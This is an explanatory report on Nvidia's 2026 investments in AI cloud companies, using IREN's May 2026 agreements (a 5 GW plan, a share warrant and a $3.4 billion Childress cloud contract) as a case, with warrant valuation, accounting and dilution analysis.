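# Nvidia's 2026 investments in AI cloud and data-center companies, with IREN as a case

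## What neoclouds are and why Nvidia finances them

Nvidia designs the chips that run most of the world's AI models. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train AI models and run them for users. Both figures had slightly more than doubled in a year. During 2026, Nvidia also became a major financier of its own customers, particularly neoclouds, young companies that rent out its chips. It bought their shares, took rights to buy more, promised to rent capacity from them and guaranteed some of their leases.

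CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and IREN are neoclouds, which Nvidia calls "AI clouds" in its filings. IREN is a former bitcoin miner that signed a set of agreements with Nvidia in May 2026. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August because the company's fiscal year 2027 began in late January 2026, finance chief Colette Kress said neoclouds should end 2026 with 8 gigawatts of installed capacity, up from about 3 a year earlier. The size of an AI data center is usually measured in electric power, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. In *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*, David Cahn says a very big data center before the AI boom was 50 megawatts.

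### What a neocloud sells, and to whom

A neocloud rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, charging per chip per hour. The price depends heavily on the length of the contract. In *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) put the mid-2026 price of Nvidia's GB300 chip at $6.75 an hour for a one-year rental and about $4 an hour for a fixed-price six-year rental. In return for the lower price, the long-term customer usually accepts a take-or-pay contract, most often for five years, under which it pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it.

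CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, earned 98% of its $2.6 billion of revenue in a recent quarter from long-term committed contracts, according to TechSpot. Many of the customers that sign such contracts are very large companies. Microsoft and Meta have signed more than $120 billion of contracts with neoclouds, according to I/O Fund, an investment research firm. Kress said demand also comes from AI start-ups, enterprises and governments, and from large cloud companies that rent capacity to supplement what they build.

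Those large cloud companies, the hyperscalers, are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a few others. Network World's *Nvidia's next move?* (2026) distinguishes traditional clouds, which rely on general-purpose processors, from neoclouds, which specialize in GPUs. That describes how each kind of company started, but by 2026 the hyperscalers were buying more from Nvidia than all its other data center customers combined. Their sources of money are a more important difference for financing. Hyperscalers have paid for most of their AI data centers with cash from their existing businesses, though Oracle, Meta and Google have all begun to borrow as well. Neoclouds have no such businesses to draw on. In the same quarter CoreWeave lost only $49 million on its operations, then paid $640 million in interest and ended with a loss of $626 million.

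### What it must pay for before it earns anything

Before the first chip arrives, someone has to secure what the industry calls land, power and shell: the site, its electricity supply and the building. An empty field will not do. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the valuable parts of a site are a large power connection, finished work on the link to the grid, permits, equipment and a construction operation that is already running. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the August call that companies often have to secure all this two or three years ahead. (Huang's resignation became public on November 12, as Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, recounts; Kress is now interim chief executive as well as finance chief.)

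Many neoclouds lease powered buildings from landlords, and the neoclouds' contracts with their own customers in effect guarantee the rent. *Neoclouds*, by measuredai, describes these landlords as mostly converted bitcoin miners that had already secured grid connections and substations for mining. It places IREN among the landlords, but IREN also sells cloud computing, so it has to finance both the site and the chips.

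The chips cost more than everything else combined. In August, Huang put the cost of one gigawatt at $60 billion, of which about $40 billion goes to Nvidia if the operator installs Vera Rubin, the generation that began shipping that month. Nvidia's share was $25 billion for the previous generation, Blackwell, and $18 billion for Hopper before it. These figures come from Nvidia, the seller, which calls the $40 billion its revenue opportunity. That amount covers processors, several kinds of networking and an add-on accelerator, so an operator that buys its network gear elsewhere pays Nvidia less.

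Other estimates are lower. Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, put the cost of a Vera Rubin site at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. He counted 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, which makes $32 billion for the computers and leaves $15 billion for the rest. Goldman Sachs assumes $80,500 and 3,000 watts per Rubin chip, $15 million per megawatt for the data center and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power supply. These assumptions imply a total of about $44 billion, including roughly $27 billion for computers. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion for a Blackwell site in late 2025, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia was already quoting $50 billion to $60 billion at the time. So $45 billion to $60 billion is a reasonable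 range for a site with current chips. Computers account for 60 to 70 percent of the cost, and most of that money goes to Nvidia.

Electricity is hard to get but is a small share of a data center's cost. In a separate model of a one-gigawatt Blackwell site, Epoch AI estimates a total cost of $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase cost spread over the life of the equipment. Its assumptions about prices and usage imply that power accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that. The Foxconn estimate of power costs for a Vera Rubin site is higher, at $1.3 billion a year. The useful life of the computers affects the total far more. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Lenders are nervous partly because nobody has run chips of this generation for seven years.

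### Why lenders ask for a guarantor

Loans typically cover 70 to 80 percent of the value of the chips, and the neocloud repays them from the rent its customers pay. A lender therefore has to judge whether customers will still be paying in year four or five, and what a used GPU will sell for if they are not. It has little price data to use because, as Nishball and colleagues point out, companies negotiate GPU rentals privately, few good price indices exist, and no active derivatives market indicates future prices. Most lenders avoid these judgments by asking for a long contract with an investment-grade customer, or a guarantee from such a company, and then basing the loan on that company's credit risk.

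This puts a new neocloud in a bind. Lenders want to see a customer first. The customer wants proof that the neocloud has enough equity to pay deposits on equipment, and equity investors want a customer and a lender in place. If the neocloud is renting its data center, the owner wants to see both before signing a lease.

Neoclouds pay much more to borrow when no financially strong company stands behind the debt. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on part of a loan backed by a contract with Meta, while its unsecured bonds yield around 10%. In the SemiAnalysis model, a rise in funding costs from 5.6% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. SemiAnalysis sells price data and due diligence to lenders in this market, so it has an interest in describing them as poorly informed. But debt investors told Cahn much the same in 2025, and the evidence of a gap between CoreWeave's two borrowing rates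 does not depend on either account.

Google's guarantee helped finance construction at Lake Mariner, a site controlled by TeraWulf, another former bitcoin miner. TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion to build 378 megawatts of capacity there, and the neocloud Fluidstack agreed to rent it for an initial ten years on behalf of the AI developer Anthropic. Fluidstack's promise alone might not have persuaded investors, so Google agreed to back it. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a payment toward the debt. Google supplied none of the construction money, and it received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for the guarantee. Epoch AI calls this vendor-supported financing, because Google designs the chips that Anthropic will use and benefits when more of them are used. Nvidia is doing something similar on a larger scale.

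### How the arrangement developed before 2026

According to the investment firm Activant Capital, neoclouds emerged to fill a gap in supply when customers of the large clouds ran into waitlists and rate limits. Cahn says the hyperscalers carried most of the risk at first, with Microsoft's commitments backing CoreWeave's early deals. At the start of 2025, Microsoft walked away from two data center leases, which Cahn interprets as a sign that it would no longer pay for the whole industry's expansion. Oracle and CoreWeave took on more of the risk, but both were much smaller than Microsoft or Amazon.

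Chipmakers then began backing their customers. During 2025 Nvidia agreed to support demand for CoreWeave's capacity if future revenue did not materialize. It also announced it would invest $10 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for each new gigawatt of data centers, up to ten gigawatts. Cahn considered such announcements closer to statements of intent than to firm commitments. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, offered OpenAI rights to as much as 10% of its shares as part of a six-gigawatt deal. Nishball and colleagues reported in June 2025 that AMD was also promising several cloud companies that it would rent back capacity they could not sell.

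By January 2026, Nvidia already owned 6.3% of CoreWeave. It also had about $3.5 billion of lease guarantees outstanding when its fiscal year began, according to its filing for the quarter to July 26 (Nvidia, 2026). But it had no warrants in publicly traded companies on its books in January, and received its first between late April and late July.

### The four tools

When Nvidia buys new shares in a neocloud, the neocloud gets cash to spend on land, power and equipment, and the value of Nvidia's stake rises or falls with the share price. The clearest example is Nvidia's $2 billion purchase of CoreWeave shares in January 2026, which Sophia reported for Reuters.

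A warrant gives its holder the right to buy new shares from the company that issued it, at a fixed exercise price, until a set date. The neocloud receives money for the shares only if Nvidia exercises the warrant, and Nvidia can let the warrant lapse if the shares are trading below the exercise price.

In a capacity commitment, Nvidia promises to pay for computing over several years. Nvidia reports two kinds in its filings. Cloud service agreements supply its own research and development, and $29 billion of these commitments was outstanding in July 2026. Another $36 billion was outstanding under AI cloud agreements, which allow the neocloud to sell the capacity to other customers instead.

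A lease guarantee requires Nvidia to cover defined lease payments if a data center's tenant defaults. In July, Nvidia could have owed at most $3.5 billion under its guarantees for neoclouds, before subtracting money the tenants had set aside in escrow.

### Nvidia's reasons

Nvidia gives speed as one reason for financing neoclouds. In a July 1, 2026 post about its capacity commitments, it promised AI companies faster access to computing "without waiting through site selection, power procurement, construction and hardware bring-up". A related reason is access to power. Nvidia told investors in its July-quarter filing that securing "land, power, and shell for data centers is a critical phase" of the build-out. Huang compared this to Nvidia's earlier dealings with memory suppliers, which had puzzled people. He said Nvidia now works with power generators and site owners around the world so that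 there will be places to install its future chips.

The reason Nvidia stresses most is access to customers other than the hyperscalers. "Beyond the hyperscalers lies a massive market anxious to adopt AI," Kress told analysts in August. These buyers have no interest in designing their own chips, and she expects them to make up roughly half of Nvidia's data center business. In the quarter to July, they accounted for $40.3 billion, or 45%, of data center revenue, compared with $48.7 billion from hyperscalers. Nvidia's figure for this group combines neoclouds with industrial and other enterprise customers, and the company does not report neoclouds separately. Kress also made a political argument, that a country will give land and power to a regional cloud company in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler.

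Nvidia's backing also helps neoclouds serve start-ups. Nishball and colleagues found that companies that run finished AI models for paying users refuse to sign for more than a year, while the few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals sometimes demand the whole contract value in advance. A neocloud can accept these customers if it can show its lender that Nvidia has committed to a minimum payment. Nvidia also collects a share of the rent above that minimum, so, in Kress's words, "we get paid twice".

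Nishball and colleagues add that a wider set of buyers makes Nvidia less dependent on the hyperscalers, which are developing competing AI chips. Nvidia puts this motive more gently. It also helps explain why Nvidia finances customers when its chips are in short supply. In the August call, Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of Nvidia's sales in the next fiscal year, but that a supply shortage would hold growth to about 70%. (By November, Kerravala reports, management had raised that to 75%.) Nvidia therefore does not need to lend out its credit to sell this year's production. The financing is easier to understand as a way to influence who gets the chips and to prepare for the time when hyperscalers can no longer guarantee other companies' loans.

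## What IREN and Nvidia agreed in May 2026

IREN started in Sydney in 2018 as Iris Energy, a bitcoin miner, according to the company profile in 24/7 Wall St.'s *IREN Archives*. Bitcoin miners run halls of specialized computers to earn newly created coins. Electricity is their largest running cost, so they had secured the large grid connections that AI companies later wanted. IREN moved into AI recently, and in the quarter to September 2025 it still earned $232.9 million from mining and only $7.3 million from renting out AI chips, according to Quartr's *IREN (IREN) Q1 2026 earnings summary*.

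At that time IREN had 3 GW of secured power, meaning electricity it had arranged to draw at its sites. By May 2026 it had 5 GW, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026), the quarterly results it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on May 7. The Sweetwater campus in Texas accounts for 2 GW of this. IREN also has a campus at Childress, Texas, the Kiowa site in Oklahoma and several smaller sites in British Columbia, and it was buying Nostrum, a Spanish developer with 490 MW. Most of this power did not yet supply an AI data center. IREN expected to have 480 MW of AI capacity by the end of 2026, a little under a tenth of the total.

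IREN's biggest customer was Microsoft, which had signed a $9.7 billion contract for computing from four new liquid-cooled data centers at Childress (Horizon 1 to 4). IREN expected the contract to bring in an average of $1.9 billion a year, so it runs for about five years.

Hardly any of this showed up in IREN's accounts. Its revenue fell from $184.7 million in the December 2025 quarter to $144.8 million in the March 2026 quarter, of which bitcoin mining still supplied $111.2 million. The price of bitcoin had fallen, and IREN was removing mining machines to make room for GPUs that were not yet earning revenue. It lost $247.8 million in the March quarter, including $140.4 million of write-downs, mostly on mining hardware. When it made the agreement with Nvidia, IREN's main asset was its access to power.

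### One headline for three arrangements

On May 7, Nvidia and IREN published a joint announcement, and IREN released its results. The deal gave Nvidia the right, which it may never use, to buy up to $2.1 billion of IREN shares. Reuters' *Nvidia to invest up to $2.1 billion in IREN* (2026) describes this right correctly later in the story, but its first line says that Nvidia "will invest" up to that sum as part of a broader deal to deploy up to 5 GW. A reader could easily conclude from that line that Nvidia was putting $2.1 billion toward 5 GW of data centers.

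The joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) covers the 5 GW plan and the share right but omits the $3.4 billion cloud contract, the only part of the deal that commits Nvidia to spend money. IREN disclosed that contract in its own results.

| Arrangement | Size | What Nvidia has to do | What IREN has to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan to support new AI data centers | Up to 5 GW, no end date | No announced minimum | No announced minimum |
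| Right to buy IREN shares | Up to 30 million shares at $70, for five years | Nothing, unless it decides to buy | Issue the shares if Nvidia buys and the conditions are met |
| Cloud contract at Childress | $3.4 billion over five years, within 60 MW | Pay for the service | Install the chips and run them |

### The plan for 5 gigawatts

The companies said they "intend to support deployment of up to 5 gigawatts" of AI infrastructure across IREN's sites "over time". The infrastructure is meant to align with DSX, Nvidia's reference design for large AI data centers built around its products. The companies expect future deployments to focus on IREN's Sweetwater site, which they want to make a flagship for DSX.

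That wording leaves the companies room to do less, because "up to" sets no minimum and "over time" sets no deadline. The companies did not announce a number of chips, a price, a payment by either side or a penalty for stopping, nor did they explain what "support" means. It could mean engineering help, introductions to customers or earlier access to chips. Earlier access would be worth a lot while Nvidia cannot make enough chips. In the legal notice attached to the announcement, IREN used standard language to describe its forward-looking statements as "neither promises nor guarantees", and that description fits the 5 GW plan.

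IREN's filing described the partnership as a collaboration across its "5GW global data center pipeline", so the plan's 5GW covers everything IREN hopes to build, including sites in countries where it had barely started. Sweetwater could supply at most 40% of the total.

The cost is another reason to doubt that the plan is a commitment. A site with current chips costs $45 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, so 5 GW would cost $225 billion to $300 billion. IREN had $2.6 billion of cash at the end of April. It already owns land and some of the electrical equipment, but these are a small part of the total. IREN would have to find customers and lenders for each new building, much as it would have without Nvidia, though its association with Nvidia should help it find both.

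The plan still gives Nvidia a large prospective site for its design, and IREN can tell customers and lenders that the main chip supplier wants it to succeed. But Nvidia has not agreed to pay for the 5 GW of data centers in the plan.

### The right to buy shares

IREN gave Nvidia a five-year right to buy up to 30 million new ordinary shares at $70 each. This is a warrant in the sense used earlier, although IREN calls it an investment right or a purchase right. The right is part of a securities purchase agreement between the two companies. Any sale would be a private placement, meaning IREN would sell the shares directly to Nvidia and not to the public.

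As with any warrant, Nvidia does not have to buy the shares, but IREN must issue them if Nvidia decides to buy and the conditions, including regulatory ones, are met. The terms also allow the number of shares to be adjusted.

IREN would receive $2.1 billion if Nvidia bought all 30 million shares at $70 each, and that total includes no payment on signing. IREN's stock closed at $56.85 that day, according to Reuters, so $70 was 23% above the market price, and Nvidia could have bought existing shares for less. The right therefore gave IREN no money for construction in May.

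It is also unclear what IREN gave the right in exchange for. In their joint announcement, the companies called it part of the 5 GW partnership. *IREN $2.1 billion private placement*, by IREN's law firm Davis Polk, instead says that IREN issued the purchase rights in connection with its agreement to provide "dedicated GPU services" to Nvidia at Childress. The two descriptions are compatible, since the companies negotiated everything together, but the law firm's version makes more commercial sense. IREN was selling computing to Nvidia and gave its customer a chance to profit from its shares, as AMD did with OpenAI. On this reading, the share right is closer to a discount on the cloud contract than to an investment in IREN.

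### The contract at Childress

Under the cloud contract, Nvidia will pay IREN $3.4 billion over five years for computing on air-cooled Blackwell GPUs. IREN will install the GPUs in 60 MW of existing data center capacity at Childress. As of May, it aimed to start bringing them into service in early 2027.

Nvidia's densest systems need liquid piped directly to the chips, and IREN is building the Horizon data centers for that purpose. Air-cooled systems can go into existing halls. IREN said it was converting such halls from mining machines to GPUs, so it doesn't have to wait for a new building and a new grid connection. But a hall stops earning mining revenue some time before it starts earning cloud revenue, as happened at IREN in the March quarter.

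The contract averages $680 million a year, which IREN rounds to $0.7 billion. That is nearly as much as IREN's total revenue for the fiscal year to June 2026, which was $707 million, including $128.8 million from AI cloud services. At the rate of its October quarter, Nvidia takes in $680 million in about half a day. The whole contract is about 5% of the $65 billion of computing that Nvidia had committed to rent from all suppliers as of July, assuming Nvidia counts the full contract in that total.

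Nvidia's one firm commitment, the contract, covers 60 MW, or 1.2% of the partnership's headline figure of 5 GW. Even that percentage may overstate the link between the contract and the partnership, because IREN listed them separately and the companies expect the partnership to concentrate on Sweetwater.

Under the contract, Nvidia pays about $11.3 million per megawatt per year for the 60 MW. It is hard to tell whether this is a normal price or Nvidia is paying extra to help a customer, because IREN measures power in two ways. In May it expected to have 480 MW at the end of 2026 and 1,210 MW a year later. In its August results, IREN (2026) gave targets of roughly 0.3 GW and 0.8 GW for the same dates and labeled them "IT", meaning power for the computers, excluding cooling and other equipment. The August figures are about 63% and 66% of the May ones. IREN may have changed its plans, but the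 similar ratios suggest that it mostly changed the unit.

If the 60 MW in the Nvidia contract is also total power, the computers get about 38 to 40 MW, and Nvidia pays $17 million to $18 million a year for each of those megawatts. Microsoft pays much less, about $9.5 million, since its $1.9 billion a year covers four data centers of 50 MW each. But the Microsoft contract is older, and IREN's prices have been rising. In August, IREN said its recent three-year contracts brought in more than $20 million per megawatt and that it was discussing new ones at about $25 million. A five-year contract normally costs less per year than a three-year one, so Nvidia's price looks ordinary for the spring of 2026 and includes no obvious subsidy. If the 60 MW is already computer power, Nvidia pays $11.3 million per megawatt, well below the prices IREN reported in August.

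IREN did not say in May whether Nvidia will use the computing for its own research or may let IREN sell it to someone else. Davis Polk uses the phrase "dedicated GPU services", which suggests the chips are reserved for Nvidia. That fits research better than resale.

Nvidia has agreed to pay the $3.4 billion for a working service, so IREN has to buy the machines, install them and get them working before the regular revenue starts. In its August list of risks, IREN warned that late delivery under its cloud contracts could reduce or delay customers' payments, make it liable for damages or give a customer the right to terminate. It had not announced what happens to the Nvidia contract specifically if the chips arrive late, or whether Nvidia pays anything in advance.

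IREN took two early steps toward doing so. It agreed to buy Mirantis, a software company, partly to help it run the Nvidia contract. Then on May 26 IREN (2026) announced a purchase agreement with the computer maker Dell and a Blackwell deployment at Childress. It also raised its target for annualized run-rate revenue to $4.4 billion, from $3.7 billion 19 days earlier. Annualized run-rate revenue is the hourly price of its rented GPUs multiplied by the hours in a year. The $0.7 billion increase matches a year's revenue from the Nvidia contract, so the Dell machines are probably the ones Nvidia will rent. In that case, Nvidia will be paying IREN to use chips that IREN has bought from Nvidia through Dell.

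### What IREN had built by December 2026

Most of the visible progress has been at Childress. IREN delivered Horizon 1 to Microsoft in August. At the end of that month it was testing Horizon 2 and finishing construction of Horizons 3 and 4, and it aimed to deliver all three by the end of the year. It had also completed its purchases of Mirantis and Nostrum and signed several AI companies as customers, including Cohere, Perplexity and a leading AI developer it did not name.

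The effect on revenue was quick. In the quarter to September 2026, IREN took in $228 million, with $200 million from AI and $28 million from mining, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*. A year earlier, the proportions were almost the reverse. The jump came mainly from the delivery of Horizon 1, according to *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界, which breaks the $200 million down into $135 million of cloud services and $65 million of leasing. IREN still lost $263 million in the quarter.

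IREN's backlog of contracts for future work also grew, rising 22% in three months to $20.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026). The full $3.4 billion from Nvidia would be about a sixth of that. So IREN has become less dependent on both Microsoft and Nvidia since May, and it has found other customers willing to pay higher prices.

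The schedule has slipped, though. In August IREN was aiming for $4 billion of annualized revenue in operation by December 31, but in November it moved that goal into 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *Three Brokerages Lower IREN Price Targets After AI Cloud Revenue Jump* (2026). The new date is January and possibly late February, because customers asked for design changes and because of supplier timing, according to *IREN Limited (IREN) Stock Analysis* from InTickers, a stock-rating site and not a strong source. A delay of a month or two is not unusual in construction, but IREN has to quadruple its annualized revenue in operation within a few months. It reported only $1 billion with its September-quarter results, the same figure as in late August. The three brokerages cut their price targets for the shares from above $70, the price at which Nvidia can buy, to between $47 and $56.

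It is unclear whether the delay affects Nvidia's chips. The highlights of IREN's August results included no update on the Nvidia contract, which is not due to start until early 2027. The halls for Nvidia already exist, so they do not depend on Horizons 3 and 4 being finished. But IREN has to install tens of thousands of GPUs at several sites at once, partly on the same campus, so a delay of a few months would not be surprising.

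IREN has power at Sweetwater but had not announced a finished AI data center there by its August results. The campus has two parts, a 1.4 GW site and a 600 MW site. In May 2026, IREN reported that it had switched on the larger site's substation in April, as planned. The substation provides only the connection to the grid. The smaller site was not due to get its own grid connection until late 2027. In May, IREN planned to open a first phase at Sweetwater during 2027 and to add more there and at Kiowa from 2028. In August, it said only that development was "progressing". The Energy Mag's *IREN Reports Q3 FY26 Results* describes the Nvidia partnership as part of a wider conversion of former bitcoin miners' power-heavy sites to AI.

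Even if IREN meets its target of 1,210 MW by the end of 2027, it will have reached about 24% of 5 GW, including the data centers for Microsoft and all other customers. The remaining power is also less certain than "secured" suggests. IREN has warned investors that its sites could get much less electricity than it expects, or get it too late. Between May and August, it also added to its list of risks that the governor of Texas had ordered an audit of all data centers going through the state grid operator's connection process. The audit is probably a greater concern for the smaller Sweetwater site, because the larger one already has a live substation.

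## What the right to buy IREN shares is worth

How many IREN shares Nvidia can buy also depends on how fast IREN builds. This condition matters much more than the regulatory ones. IREN's co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, said on the May 7 results call that the right vests, or becomes usable, only as Nvidia GPUs go into service at IREN's sites, and that it vests in full only at 600,000 GPUs. IREN was aiming for 150,000 by the end of 2026.

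IREN planned to run those 150,000 GPUs on 480 MW, or 3.2 kW each. At that rate, 600,000 GPUs would need about 1.9 GW, which is far less than the 5 GW in the headline but far more than the 1.21 GW IREN hopes to have at the end of 2027. So Nvidia is unlikely to be able to buy all 30 million shares before 2028, and any delay at Sweetwater would push the date back. Roberts did not say how many shares vest at each stage, or whether chips IREN ordered before the deal, such as those for Microsoft, count toward the total. If they do and vesting is proportional, 150,000 GPUs would let Nvidia buy 7.5 million shares.

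### What Nvidia gains and IREN receives

IREN gets no cash from the right until Nvidia exercises it. If the whole right has vested, Nvidia's gain at that moment is:

30 million × max(share price − $70, 0)

At a share price of $50, Nvidia would not use the right and IREN would receive nothing. At $70, Nvidia's gain would still be zero. At $120, Nvidia would pay $2.1 billion for shares worth $3.6 billion, a gain of $1.5 billion.

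The right is a poor source of construction money because IREN receives the $2.1 billion only if its shares have done well, and it could then raise the same sum more cheaply. At a share price of $120, for example, it could sell 17.5 million shares to the public instead of 30 million to Nvidia.

The money would probably also come late. As The Next Web's *NVIDIA takes $2.1bn warrant in IREN* points out, Nvidia chooses when to pay. IREN pays no dividends, so Nvidia loses no income by waiting. If it bought early, it would spend the $2.1 billion sooner and lose the chance to walk away if the shares fell. On purely financial grounds, Nvidia should wait until close to the deadline in May 2031. By then, IREN will need to have paid for most of what it now plans to build. Nvidia could buy earlier to help a partner that was short of cash, but it has not promised to.

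### The value on the day of the deal

The right was worth something in May even though the shares were trading below $70, because they had five years to rise and Nvidia could lose nothing if they fell. The usual way to price this kind of right is the Black–Scholes formula:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is the value of the right to buy one share. S is the share price of $56.85, K is the exercise price of $70, and T is the five years the right lasts. r is the interest rate, assumed to be 4% a year. N(d) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve, falls below d.

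The remaining input, σ, is the shares' volatility, or how widely their returns spread over a year. Its value over the next five years is unknown. A volatility of 60% corresponds to typical daily moves of nearly 4%, and 80% to about 5%. IREN's shares rose 5.4% on June 12, according to MarketBeat (2026), which suggests that the stock is volatile, though one day is too little data for an estimate.

With 60% volatility, d₁ is 0.66 and d₂ is −0.68. The first term of the formula comes to $42.46 and the second to $14.29, so the right to buy one share is worth $28.18. Multiplied by 30 million, that is $845 million. Other volatilities give quite different answers:

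| Volatility | Value per share | Value of the whole right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | $19.50 | $0.58 billion |
| 60% | $28.20 | $0.85 billion |
| 80% | $35.70 | $1.07 billion |
| 100% | $41.80 | $1.25 billion |

High volatility helps Nvidia because it shares in large gains but not in large losses. The interest rate has little effect. Using 4.6% instead of 4% adds only about $13 million to the value, and 4.6% is the effective rate on the five-year notes Nvidia issued in June.

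The share price matters more. At 60% volatility, each $1 increase in IREN's share price adds about $22 million to the value of the right. The shares rose roughly 9% in extended trading after the announcement, which would raise the value from $845 million to about $960 million. However, the $56.85 share price behind the $845 million figure was set before investors knew that Nvidia might receive 30 million new shares. A standard correction for those extra shares lowers that figure by about 10%, to roughly $765 million.

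All these figures assume that Nvidia can exercise the whole right. The formula has no term for vesting, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

### The value in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia has published one number to compare with this. NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) values all the company's warrants in public companies at $824 million as of July 26. Their notional value was $4.8 billion, which here appears to mean the sum Nvidia would pay to exercise all of them. IREN's right accounts for only $2.1 billion of that notional value, and the $824 million also covers the other $2.7 billion of warrants, so its closeness to $845 million is misleading.

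Those other warrants are almost certainly in Corning, which makes fiber-optic cable for data centers, though this is an inference because Nvidia does not name the issuers. On May 6, the day before the IREN deal, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Inks $500 Million Deal for Shares in Fiber Maker Corning* (2026) reported that Nvidia could buy up to 15 million Corning shares at $180 each, which comes to exactly $2.7 billion. Nvidia says its warrants run for three to five years, which also fits. IREN's runs for five and Corning's for three, according to Sherwood News' *Corning spikes after Nvidia invests $500 million in the fiber-optics company*.

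(Nvidia also paid Corning $500 million for a second, "pre-funded" warrant on 3 million shares, with an exercise price of a hundredth of a cent. That is practically the same as owning the shares, and it adds only $300 to the notional value. Nvidia probably reports it with its shareholdings.)

The same formula gives a rough value for the $180 warrant. Corning is a steadier company than IREN, so 40% is a reasonable guess for its volatility. Sources differ on its share price before the deal. The Next Web (2026) put it in the mid-$150s, while a midday quote in MT Newswires' *Corning to Expand Optical Connectivity Capacity Under Nvidia Deal* (2026) implies that the shares had closed at $196.50 the day before. The formula values the warrant at about $0.6 billion with the lower price and $1.0 billion with the higher one. Adding $845 million for IREN gives a total of $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion,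 around twice what Nvidia reported.

A fall in share prices could explain part of the gap, since Nvidia's figure depends on prices in late July rather than early May. But for the total to be $824 million if Corning's warrant was still worth $0.6 billion, IREN's shares would have had to fall to about $25. They had closed at $59.77 on June 12, six weeks earlier.

The vesting condition could explain much more. If Nvidia assumed that only half of the IREN shares would vest, the $845 million would fall to about $420 million. Corning's warrant has no comparable condition, since Nvidia can exercise it at any time, according to MT Newswires.

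Nvidia may also have used a lower volatility, or applied a discount because it could not easily resell the shares. It classes the valuation as Level 3, the accounting category for estimates that depend on inputs nobody can observe in a market. It did not disclose those inputs, so we cannot tell which of these explanations is right or how much each contributes. But if the second issuer is Corning, Nvidia must have valued the IREN right at less than $824 million, and probably at no more than a few hundred million.

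### What "substantially deferred" means

Nvidia received the warrants without a separate cash payment. It recorded them as an asset "with the corresponding benefit substantially deferred", meaning that it kept most of their starting value out of its profit for the time being, rather than reporting a profit on the day it received them. Any later change in their value goes straight into other income, which is separate from revenue and operating profit.

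Suppose a warrant is worth $400 million when Nvidia receives it and $450 million at the end of the quarter. Nvidia then records an asset of $450 million, reports the $50 million increase as other income, and defers most of the original $400 million.

Nvidia did not say when it will recognize the deferred part, or on which line of its income statement. Companies normally defer a benefit like this when they regard it as part of a larger commercial deal, and then recognize it over the course of the deal. That would fit Nvidia's dealings with IREN, which both supplies computing to Nvidia and buys its chips. The full $824 million is too small to make Nvidia's results look much better, at 1.4% of the $59.7 billion it earned in that quarter.

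### The cost to IREN's other shareholders

If Nvidia exercises the right, IREN issues new shares and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company. IREN had 283.5 million shares in November 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy's *IREN Ltd financial data*. Another 30 million would give Nvidia 9.6% of the enlarged company. The percentage will be lower if IREN has issued many other shares by then.

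The other shareholders lose less in value than in ownership, because Nvidia pays for its shares. If IREN's shares would be worth $120 each without the right, the 283.5 million shares are worth $34.0 billion. Nvidia's purchase adds $2.1 billion in cash and raises the count to 313.5 million shares, each worth about $115. The other shareholders lose 4% of a holding that has more than doubled since May. If the shares stay below $70, the right costs them nothing.

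IREN has been diluting its shareholders much more in other ways. It raised the limit on its program for selling new shares at market prices to $6 billion, according to the investment site Value the Markets. Selling the full amount at $60 a share would create 100 million new shares, more than three times as many as Nvidia can buy. The same site reports that JP Morgan had a negative rating on the stock because the bank doubted that IREN could grow without reducing the value of existing shares.

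IREN has also sold convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares. The initial conversion price was about $73.07, according to an IREN filing carried by FinancialReports. At that price, $2.1 billion of notes would convert into 28.7 million shares, nearly the same number that Nvidia can buy. Unlike Nvidia, noteholders pay at the start, so IREN can spend the money on construction right away, but it has to repay the notes if the shares do badly and the holders don't convert.

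### What IREN gets in return

Corning received $500 million when it made its deal, while any compensation to IREN for the right has to come from the rest of its agreement. If the right was in effect a discount on the $3.4 billion cloud contract, a value of $845 million would amount to 25% off.

The vesting condition makes that reading less convincing. IREN's other air-cooled halls hold about 410 GPUs per megawatt, so the 60 MW for Nvidia should hold roughly 25,000, about 4% of the 600,000 needed for the right to vest in full. It would have made little sense for IREN to tie the right to so many other chips if it had meant it as a discount on this contract alone.

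IREN seems to be rewarding Nvidia for helping to fill its sites. Roberts told analysts that Nvidia is "a partner who wins as we deliver". Nvidia now has an extra reason to give IREN the support that the 5 GW plan doesn't define.

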